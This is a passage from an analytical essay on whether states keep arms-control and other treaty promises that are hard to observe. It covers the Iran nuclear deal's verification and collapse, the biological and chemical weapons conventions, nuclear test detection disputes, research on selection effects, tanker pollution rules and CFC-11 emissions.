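| United States and European Union | Not undermine Iran's normal trade | Poorly: motives and economic effects were disputed | Each side blamed the other for weak results |

The uranium limit was a proxy for the ability to build a bomb quickly. The permitted 300 kg of compound contained about 203 kg of uranium, of which 3.67 per cent, or about 7.4 kg, was uranium-235. Even with perfect equipment, Iran could have extracted less than a third of the 25 kg the IAEA associates with one weapon. It would have had to enrich much more uranium first, while inspectors were monitoring it. American officials estimated that the limits together lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

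None of this would have revealed a secret plant like the one at Yongbyon, so the JCPOA also covered the supply chain. The IAEA could monitor Iran's production of uranium concentrate for 25 years and of the main centrifuge parts for 20. A hidden plant would have needed both, so Iran would have had to divert them from places the inspectors were watching or build a second, secret supply. Inspectors could therefore address part of the completeness problem by counting known stocks. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol.

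While the deal was in force, the IAEA reported every quarter on how much enriched uranium and heavy water Iran held. In February 2018 it found about 110 kg of enriched uranium, roughly half the limit. Iran exceeded the heavy water limit twice in 2016, each time by less than a tonne, and responded by shipping some abroad. Its record on these quantity limits was therefore very good, though short.

### The ban on weapons design

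Section T of the Iran deal banned, among other things, computer models of nuclear explosions and certain detonators suited to a bomb. Iran could use multi-point detonators and very fast cameras for non-nuclear purposes if a commission of the parties approved and the work was monitored. But Iran did not have to declare the relevant laboratories, and Section T contained no inspection procedure of its own. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, who then led the IAEA, said that the agency's tools in this area were limited. Russia maintained that the IAEA had no mandate to check compliance with Section T. Inspectors could request access to suspicious sites under other parts of the deal, but they needed grounds for suspicion, and a dispute over access could take up to 24 days to resolve.

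PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran ran an organised weapons programme until 2003. On the enforcement view, the ban on weapons design (Section T) should therefore have been the first promise to drift. Yet nobody has publicly shown that Iran broke it while the deal was in force, and American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel said otherwise when it attacked Iran that June. This record is modest evidence against the claim about drift, and would be stronger if anyone had been in a position to check for violations.

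### Sanctions lifted, benefits disputed

Iran could check the legal part of sanctions relief by reading official journals. In January 2016 the European Union ended its oil embargo, the United States stopped threatening foreign companies that traded in listed sectors, and Iranian banks rejoined the international payments network. Iran's oil exports roughly doubled, and its economy grew by more than 12 per cent in the first year, mostly because of oil.

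The wider benefits were disappointing. The United States still barred most American companies from dealing with Iran and kept Iran out of the dollar system. Large European banks avoided Iran because they feared penalties like the $8.9 billion that BNP Paribas had agreed to pay in 2014 for violating American sanctions. In April 2016 the head of Iran's central bank said that his country had gained "almost nothing". Iran's national airline received only three of the 180 aircraft it ordered from Airbus and Boeing.

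Iran blamed American intimidation for the shortfall in trade, while American officials blamed Iran's opaque banks, corruption and support for armed groups. Both were probably right in part, but no inspector could say how much trade would have taken place without either obstacle. It was equally hard to judge what would break the American promise not to undermine trade. In July 2017 the White House said that President Trump had urged other leaders to stop doing business with Iran. Iran's foreign minister called this a violation, though Washington had not reimposed any of the lifted sanctions.

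### An open exit

On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew from the Iran deal and ordered sanctions reimposed. The IAEA had consistently reported that Iran was within the main limits, but Trump based his case on other objections. He said that the limits would expire, that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's regional allies, and that inspectors had too little access to military sites. He also cited documents that Israel had taken from an Iranian archive, which mostly concerned weapons work before 2003. Good monitoring had reduced the uncertainty about Iran's uranium, but Trump still left because he wanted a different deal.

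The American promise to lift sanctions was as easy to observe as any in the agreement, and the United States abandoned it in a televised speech. Iran and the European governments objected at once, but neither could impose a penalty that mattered much to Washington. European companies left Iran because they valued the American market more. The United States withdrew openly rather than drifting out of compliance, but Iklé's point about missing penalties still applies.

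Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits in steps, announcing each one. In July 2019 it passed the 300 kg stockpile limit and, a week later, the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit. By January 2020 it had resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant under a mountain, and declared that it no longer accepted any limit on its centrifuges. It enriched to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. Iran argued that the deal allowed it to stop performing its obligations if others stopped performing theirs. It wanted the inspectors to see the early steps because they were meant as pressure for the return of sanctions relief, and they could not have served that purpose in secret.

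Iran then began to reduce the monitoring as well. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed all the cameras and other equipment installed under the JCPOA. The IAEA (2025) reported that, as a result, it had lost track of Iran's centrifuges, centrifuge parts and uranium concentrate, and could not recover this knowledge. Inspectors who return can count what Iran shows them, but they cannot work out what it made while the cameras were gone. The supply-chain checks that had made it difficult to build a secret plant no longer worked.

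### The inspectors shut out

Until June 2025 the IAEA still inspected Iran's declared sites almost daily. On 12 June its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The next day Israel began twelve days of attacks, which the United States joined, and Iran closed the damaged sites to inspectors. Britain, France and Germany brought back United Nations sanctions in September under a clause in the JCPOA arrangements, though Iran, Russia and China rejected the move. An agreement reached in Cairo that month to resume inspections never took effect, and Iran declared it terminated on 20 November, according to the IAEA (2026).

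A second war began on 28 February 2026, and its heaviest fighting lasted until April. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that by November the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. If all of the 440.9 kg was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's figure for one weapon. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the 60 per cent stock probably survived the 2025 strikes. The IAEA did not find that Iran was building a bomb, but said it lacked the evidence to conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use.

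Iran has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the IAEA has never inspected. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and that inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in a network of tunnels, but the agency has not confirmed its exact location. Under a safeguards rule called modified Code 3.1, Iran should have declared the plant as soon as it decided to build it, but Iran stopped applying that rule in 2021.

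In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Since February, inspectors have been able to work only at the Bushehr power station. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that at the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. In an opposing statement, Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had received credible guarantees.

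Iran has an obvious motive for hiding its uranium, but its security argument also has some basis. Attacks have twice followed IAEA findings, and inspectors who found the uranium would also be identifying a target. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore about as severe as it can be. In November the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said this could tempt inspectors to spy for Washington, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote to assure Iran that inspectors would try to protect what they learned.

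## What do the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests show?

North Korea and Iran made their deals with a few opponents who watched them closely. The bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests are open to every country, and they differ greatly in how much members can check one another's compliance.

| Treaty | What it bans | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | Nobody: the treaty has no inspectors |
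| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons | An inspectorate in The Hague |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Each state, with its own sensors |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 (not yet in force) | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide sensor network, and inspectors once the treaty is in force |

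### A ban without inspectors

A biological weapons programme leaves little for an inspector to find. A vial of bacteria can seed a full production run within days, and the fermenters used can also make vaccines and be sterilised after a weapons run. Ifft points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the "capability" to make biological weapons, so having it is very little evidence of a weapons programme. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

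The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued about that explanation for more than a decade.

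Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, exposed the scale of the Soviet programme after he defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied everything. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was hiding a similar programme. If they were sincere, the Soviet Union cheated partly to guard against American cheating that nobody could rule out.

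In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants. The Soviet Union left its weapons programme out of its declarations. For decades fewer than half the members filed one in a typical year, but in the early 2020s the number rose to about 100 out of more than 180. Nobody checks the declarations, so the higher return rate is little evidence that they are complete.

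The United States still can't tell whether some old programmes have ended. Extracts from its 2019 compliance report, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, say that the US lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated a suspected past programme, or to conclude that Russia had. But the report said that North Korea had an offensive programme.

States that comply suffer too, because they have no inspectors' report to cite when accused of violations. The U.S. State Department's *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020) rejects as groundless Russian charges about a public health laboratory in Georgia where American army researchers worked. In 2022 Russia took similar charges about laboratories in Ukraine to the Security Council, where only China voted with it.

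### Why the protocol of 2001 failed

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials said that the protocol would not catch cheats, and that visits would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. This combination of weak detection and high exposure puts a technology in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

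But the protocol had other problems. American drug companies had lobbied against intrusive visits, and the new Bush administration distrusted arms control treaties in general. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities, which other states feared would narrow the ban. Iran, China and several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls. After the United States rejected the text, none of these other governments had to decide whether to accept it, so nobody knows how many would have.

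That September *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment. The government called this defensive research, which the Convention permits, but it had not mentioned the projects in its yearly declarations. Some arms control lawyers thought that the bomblet broke the ban. Whether or not the projects were illegal, they show that the United States had something to hide from inspectors.

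### 72,304 tonnes and a perfume bottle

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits declared military sites and a selection of chemical factories. Eight members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors watched the destruction plants at work. Russia finished destroying its share, about 40,000 tonnes, in September 2017. The United States finished destroying about 27,800 tonnes on 7 July 2023, which eliminated the last declared stockpile.

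The Convention set a deadline of 2007 and allowed extensions to 2012, but the United States finished eleven years after the extended deadline. The U.S. State Department explains that changes in American law required research into alternatives to transporting and burning the weapons. The United States reported its progress at every regular session of the OPCW's council. The delay was the mildest kind of drift. Close observation did not prevent it, but probably made it easier for other members to believe that the cause was innocent.

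The Convention has a much worse record with undeclared stocks. Libya joined in 2004 but kept back several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent, which were discovered only after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which foreign governments helped to remove and destroy. OPCW experts then found so many gaps in the declaration that Syria had to amend it repeatedly. Sarin killed dozens more people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and OPCW investigators later attributed several sarin and chlorine attacks to the Syrian air force. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it might have to visit more than 100 sites, far more than he had declared.

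Two poisonings attributed to Russia involved much smaller quantities. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. It later killed a local woman whose partner had found the discarded perfume bottle containing it. In 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with a similar agent. The OPCW confirmed the type of agent in both cases but did not say who used it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the Salisbury attack, and several Western governments blamed the Russian state for the attack on Navalny. Russia denies involvement in either.

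Routine inspections are unlikely to find a few grams of poison. The Convention also lets each member keep up to a tonne of the most toxic agents for research and protection, so even a nerve agent in a military laboratory may be lawful, depending on its intended use.

### The inspection that nobody requests

Negotiators designed challenge inspections for such suspicions. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory, declared or not, though no member has ever done so. The suspected state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. But the state can keep the inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they land, and can cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

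One reason is that an inspection could easily backfire. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site hides nerve agent, and that inspectors would find it half the time if it were there. The inspection would then find nothing six times in ten. The accuser would still have reason to think there was a two-thirds chance that the site hid nerve agent, but the accused could publicly cite the clean report. A request may also reveal an intelligence source, and the accused state can respond by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's bases.

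Members also have less confrontational options. They can ask each other for clarification in private, and Britain invited the OPCW to test samples from Salisbury, where the evidence was, instead of demanding entry to a Russian laboratory, where someone could have removed a small bottle within hours. The United States weakened challenge inspections further with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. Each year without a request probably makes the first one harder to make, because it will look like an extraordinary accusation. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some violations, but nobody has good evidence of that.

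### Hearing a nuclear explosion

The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, on which negotiators had failed to agree whether to allow three inspections or seven. It banned the tests that states could detect from a distance, using satellites to see the flashes and aircraft to collect radioactive debris. Its first three members, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, moved their testing underground. The most serious suspicion of a breach dates from September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans. A White House panel thought it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many other analysts suspect an Israeli test.

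In 1974 another treaty between Washington and Moscow set a limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study from a Berlin research institute, says that allegations of cheating and mutual distrust kept this treaty out of force until 1990. Seismologists could easily detect the tests but had to estimate their size from the tremor's magnitude, and the rock at the main Soviet site carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada. By a common approximation, magnitude rises by 0.75 when the yield grows tenfold. Undercorrecting for the rock by 0.3 would therefore make a lawful 150-kiloton test look like one of about 375 kilotons. In 1988 each side let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and later analysis found the Soviet tests broadly consistent with the limit.

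The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but small ones are hard to detect. The ground is never still, so a station has to pick a signal out of the noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard method. Software divides the average movement in a short time window by the average in a long one, and reports a signal when the ratio passes a set threshold. A threshold low enough to catch weak explosions also produces many false alarms. Analysts then look for signals at several stations that could have come from one source. A group of 16 instruments can in theory detect a signal four times weaker than one instrument can alone.

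The detection limit therefore depends on the place, the noise and the method. The CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation in Vienna, stated that its network's limit is about 500 tonnes of TNT. Comparing signals with recordings of past events can lower this limit, because a faint signal with a familiar shape stands out from the noise. Kitov used this technique on three days of data from a region of north-western China and found 30 small events where the official bulletin listed one. Most occurred at times that suggest mining, and no analyst had yet checked the automatic results.

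A tester can also weaken the seismic signal of an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a US National Academies of Sciences study that put the reduction at up to 70-fold in salt and 20- to 40-fold in hard rock. In theory, a 20-fold reduction would make a 10-kiloton test look like one of 500 tonnes. But Kitov estimates that even one kiloton needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius. Ten kilotons would need ten times the volume, or a radius of about 43 metres, and radioactive gas could still leak through cracks in the rock and reveal the test.

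### How small is zero?

The 1996 treaty sets no minimum yield and doesn't define a nuclear explosion. Under the American "zero-yield" reading, it bans any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but still permits subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting one. Liang says that all the negotiating parties understood the ban this way. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, say that states never agreed on a definition and chose to leave the limit undefined. The treaty's text doesn't settle which account is right, so a government could adopt a looser reading without announcing it.

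The wording of a definition could affect which tests a treaty covers. The 1990 protocol to the 150-kiloton treaty, for example, describes an explosion as the release of nuclear energy from an "explosive canister". The U.S. State Department takes this to mean that the canister must break, so a small chain reaction inside a steel vessel that stayed intact would not count as an explosion.

SWP estimates that an American subcritical experiment releases about as much nuclear energy as a tenth of a milligram of TNT. The CTBTO's network may miss tests across the huge range of yields between that and 500 tonnes, all of which the American reading forbids. According to the National Academies study, tests below 100 tonnes can help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, and tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton can help to improve warhead designs.

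### The signal of 22 June 2020

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide its testing. His colleague Christopher Yeaw then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's test site. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion. Six days later he called it "a probable explosion", according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

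China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. Salem (2026) reports in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* that by August 2026 Yeaw was saying the suspected Chinese testing justified American preparations. But China also has a motive to test, since it has carried out only 45 known tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States.

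Independent monitors could not settle the matter. The CTBTO reported two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far weaker than an explosion of 500 tonnes of TNT, and said it could not confidently determine their cause from its data. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found a wave pattern consistent with an explosion. But it said that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one group of tunnels from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change, though China could have used another part of the site.

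SWP is more suspicious, though it calls the evidence inconclusive. It interprets the second event as the collapse of an underground cavern after the first. It multiplies the American estimate of 10 tonnes by a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, and argues that the resulting 200 to 400 tonnes is too much for a lawful experiment. But this calculation assumes the decoupling it is meant to support. Without a cavity, the explosion would have been about 10 tonnes, which ordinary explosives could produce. The CTBTO's coordinates also place the two events almost 60 km apart, too far for a single cavern, although coordinates for such faint signals may be badly wrong.

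An on-site inspection might have found radioactive traces, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China, so both parties to the dispute have helped to keep inspectors away. A 2020 American report quoted by The War Zone also accused China of frequently blocking data from the monitoring stations on its territory. SWP says that China and Russia both declined an American invitation to send observers to the Nevada test site.

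### Disputes at the edge of detection

The hardest disputes under these bans concern acts that others can barely detect, or whose purpose they can't see. Nobody disputes that Russia destroyed its 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and seismologists recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Within months of a magnitude 4.8 tremor near Lop Nur in February 2022, *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) showed that it resembled earlier earthquakes more than past nuclear tests.

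This pattern is weaker evidence of cheating than it may seem. Disputes would gather near the detection limit even if violations were spread evenly, because strong signals leave little to dispute and violations that leave no signal go unnoticed. Most of Biopreparat's work, for example, caused no dispute before 1989 because outsiders did not know about it. Better sensors may produce more disputes by picking up faint signals that older ones would have missed. In September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

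Syria fits the pattern only in part. Its hidden stocks were hard to find, but its gas attacks were easy to notice because they filled hospitals with victims. The government carried them out anyway, and its leaders had good reason to expect that they would survive being caught. Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation in 2017. American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 did not immediately stop the attacks, and the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

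Some restraint also held where nobody could check it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Convention existed, and the United States destroyed its stocks without foreign inspectors. The one known lapse was small. CIA staff kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders, and a Senate committee revealed this in 1975. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States had little incentive to keep them.

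By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union detected each other's violations of the 1963 treaty. The treaty forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the tester's borders, and several American and Soviet tests did so. Each side complained, but neither thought the leaks serious enough to abandon the treaty, and both went on testing.

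## Is observability the cause, or do states sign only what they would have done anyway?

States keep most of their treaty promises, but this may be because they sign only treaties that require little of them. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) illustrates the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She hears few mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

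Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts the tariffs by 5 per cent survives if each country responds to cheating by suspending the deal for two periods. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishments. Even the threat of ending the deal for ever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. In the model, each country can see the other's tariffs. If cheating might go unnoticed, the expected punishment shrinks, and the countries could sustain only a shallower treaty.

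Most treaties carry weak penalties, so Downs and colleagues expect most of them to be shallow. By their count, SALT II allowed nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues accept that the INF Treaty and the later reductions in long-range weapons look deep, but suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system would have brought many of those cuts anyway. These deeper treaties had far more inspection than SALT, which is consistent with observability mattering, but Gorbachev's change of policy could explain both the inspections and the cuts.

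Governments choose which promises to sign, which could distort a comparison of visible and hidden promises in either direction. Inspected promises may have good records only because governments accept inspectors where they have little to give up, as Russia perhaps did with New START's warhead limit. But governments also avoid promises that a rival could secretly break, such as a ban on underground nuclear tests in 1963. The hidden promises they sign will therefore tend to be ones they have little reason to break, and will look safer than hidden promises in general.

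### Does signing change behaviour?

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to measure selection in a monetary treaty. Countries that sign Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and similar transactions. Between 1967 and 1997, signatories had such restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and other members in 76 per cent. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, had earlier allowed for measurable differences between the two groups and still found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

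But much of the improvement came before the signature. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they did so. The Fund usually waited until a country had removed most of its restrictions before urging it to sign, so signing may have certified a change that had already happened.

To separate the two effects, von Stein estimated three equations together to predict which countries sign, which signatories impose restrictions, and which non-signatories do. An unmeasurable factor, such as a government's commitment to open markets, might make a country both more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions. This would appear as a correlation between the unexplained parts of the equations, and the method removes its influence. Signing still made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first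 year after a country lifted them, but had almost no effect after that. By this estimate, selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect that the standard method had found.

The managerial school would answer that negotiations can change what governments want, so a treaty may have partly shaped what a state "would have done anyway". Simmons and Hopkins (2005), replying to von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government that means to sign may start complying before it does, and once it has signed it has a reputation to lose.

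Simmons and Hopkins also dispute the statistics. Von Stein had changed several parts of the calculation at once, and when they isolated the correction for selection, it lowered the estimate by only about four points. They then matched signatories with non-signatories that had similar economies and the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 points less likely to have restrictions, but with fewer than 50 matched pairs, the margin of error ran from 4 to 43 points. Matching also removes only measured differences, so von Stein's objection still partly holds.

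Both studies test whether signing a promise changes behaviour, so neither tests the effect of observability. Testing the claim about drift requires comparing promises that are easy to observe with promises that are hard to observe. That comparison is more reliable when the same countries have made both kinds of promise, because differences between countries then cannot explain the result.

### Two rules for the same ships

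Oil tankers offer the clearest comparison of this kind. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) studied the two rules that Chayes and Chayes also describe, one limiting what captains discharged at sea and the other requiring special equipment. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same years, and owners or captains could save money by breaking either.

After delivering its cargo, a tanker would fill some tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo stuck to the tank walls, and the captain pumped it overboard with the dirty water. This came to 400 tonnes of oil on an average voyage, according to Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995). The strictest discharge limit allowed one part in 15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, or less than 7 tonnes for the same tanker.

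| | Discharge limits | Equipment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No visible oil within 50 miles of a coast, at most 60 litres a mile farther out, and at most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per voyage | Separate ballast tanks, equipment for washing tanks with crude oil, or both, depending on the ship's age |
| Cost | Careful practice could save oil worth $17,000 a voyage | Separate tanks cost $5 million per new tanker, plus $1,500 a voyage |
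| Politics | Oil and shipping companies generally in favour | Most shipping states against |
| Who could notice a breach | Patrol aircraft and ships, and inspectors at oil-loading ports | Shipyards, and inspectors in any port |
| Penalty | Prosecution, for some breaches only by the state where the ship was registered | Prosecution, or detention in port |
| Compliance | Discharges of three to thirty times the limit, 1954–1978 | Almost perfect |

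The costs come from Mitchell's 1995 account, and the compliance figures come from Downs and colleagues' summary of his research. The figure for discharges covers the years before the equipment rule, when the limits were somewhat different. But Mitchell also compared compliance with the two rules over the same period, and found it was far higher for the equipment rule.

If states comply mainly with undemanding rules, as the selection objection holds, tanker owners should have obeyed the cheap discharge limits and avoided buying the tanks, but the opposite happened. Shipping states had accepted the tank requirement largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Obeying the discharge limits also saved oil, which complicates the comparison. But oil companies liked the strictest limit because it forced independent tanker owners to save oil they would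 otherwise have dumped, so the saving presumably went to whoever owned the cargo.

Mitchell gives four reasons for the equipment rule's success, and visibility is only one of them. The rule also allowed penalties that owners took seriously, cost governments less because it used existing inspection systems, and prevented most violations instead of just deterring them. Ships had to carry a certificate showing that they met the rules, and a port could detain a ship without one. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. Downs and colleagues therefore treat the case as evidence for enforcement.

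Visibility and punishment are hard to separate here, because detention works only if the violation is still there when the ship reaches port. If an inspector at each port has a one in ten chance of noticing a missing ballast tank, a ship that calls at 20 ports a year has an 88 per cent chance of being found out within the year. Oil pumped out at night, by contrast, may have drifted away by the time an aircraft passes. In the earlier deterrence formula, the equipment rule raised both *p*, the chance of detection, and *r*, the chance of punishment.

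States could sometimes detect violations of the discharge limits. A tanker that arrived to load oil with spotless tanks had almost certainly dumped what was left of its last cargo. But the states that could notice this were oil exporters, which presumably had little interest in delaying their customers.

American pressure is another possible cause. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how leadership of the campaign passed from Britain to the United States, which was more powerful and cared much more about the problem. That helps explain why the equipment rule existed, but it explains the difference in compliance less well, since the United States could also have put pressure on ships that broke the discharge limits.

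Few other treaties allow so close a comparison. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, warns that the nature of a problem influences both the rules states write and how well they keep them. Relatively few factories made the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, while millions of people could trade in endangered species. The ozone rules are therefore easier to monitor and easier to obey, so a better record under them would not prove that monitoring caused it. The tanker study largely avoids this difficulty because both rules dealt with the same oil on the same ships.

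### A banned gas in the air

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol later provided a separate test. Factories used CFC-11, one of the banned gases, to make insulating foam. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop producing it, and the worldwide total that countries reported had been close to zero since 2006. The gas stays in the atmosphere for about half a century and spreads around the globe, so scientists can estimate total emissions by measuring how quickly its concentration falls at a few remote stations.

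In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed, and estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 companies in China using CFC-11 to make foam, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. In 2019 another team used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Nobody located the rest, partly because many regions have no station close enough.

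Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, similar to their level before the rise. Old foam and equipment still leak the gas, so emissions would not drop to zero even if all production stopped.

Emissions fell soon after producers and the Chinese government learned that others could see them, although the promise and most of the instruments had not changed. This supports the claim that observability affects compliance, but China also inspected factories and shut down illegal production, so exposure did not work alone. Changing winds can affect such estimates from year to year, though the scientists tried to allow for that, and changes in the price of substitutes may have contributed to the fall. The Chinese government may also not have known how much its own companies were producing. In that case the measurements helped it find offenders, as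 the managerial school would expect, as well as putting it under pressure.

### What the record leaves out

Air samples reveal CFC-11 emissions even when nobody admits to them. For most promises that are hard to observe, outsiders learn whether a state complied only when an official defects, an archive opens, a government falls or an accident happens. Relying on such events can make compliance with these promises look better or worse than it is.

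Suppose states make 100 visible promises and break 10, and all 10 breaches are detected. They also make 100 hidden promises and break 40, but only 8 of those breaches are detected. A scholar who assumes that states complied wherever no breach was detected will count 10 breaches among the visible promises and 8 among the hidden ones, and conclude that observability makes little difference.

A more cautious scholar who leaves out every hidden promise for which there is no evidence creates the opposite bias, because breaches are more likely to leave evidence than compliance is. A defector may reveal a secret weapons laboratory, for example, but no comparable witness comes forward to show that a state has none. If good evidence of compliance turns up for only 3 of the 60 hidden promises that states kept, the scholar will have 11 cases, 8 of them breaches. The apparent rate of cheating will then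 be 73 per cent, when the true rate is 40 per cent.

The least biased evidence comes from events that expose a country's secrets whether or not it has cheated. Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed a hidden enrichment programme, but a long search after the 2003 invasion found no active weapons programmes. The fall of Gaddafi revealed hidden chemical shells. These cases are few, and they come from dictatorships that other governments already distrusted. The Senate inquiry that found the CIA's shellfish toxin is a rare example from a democracy.

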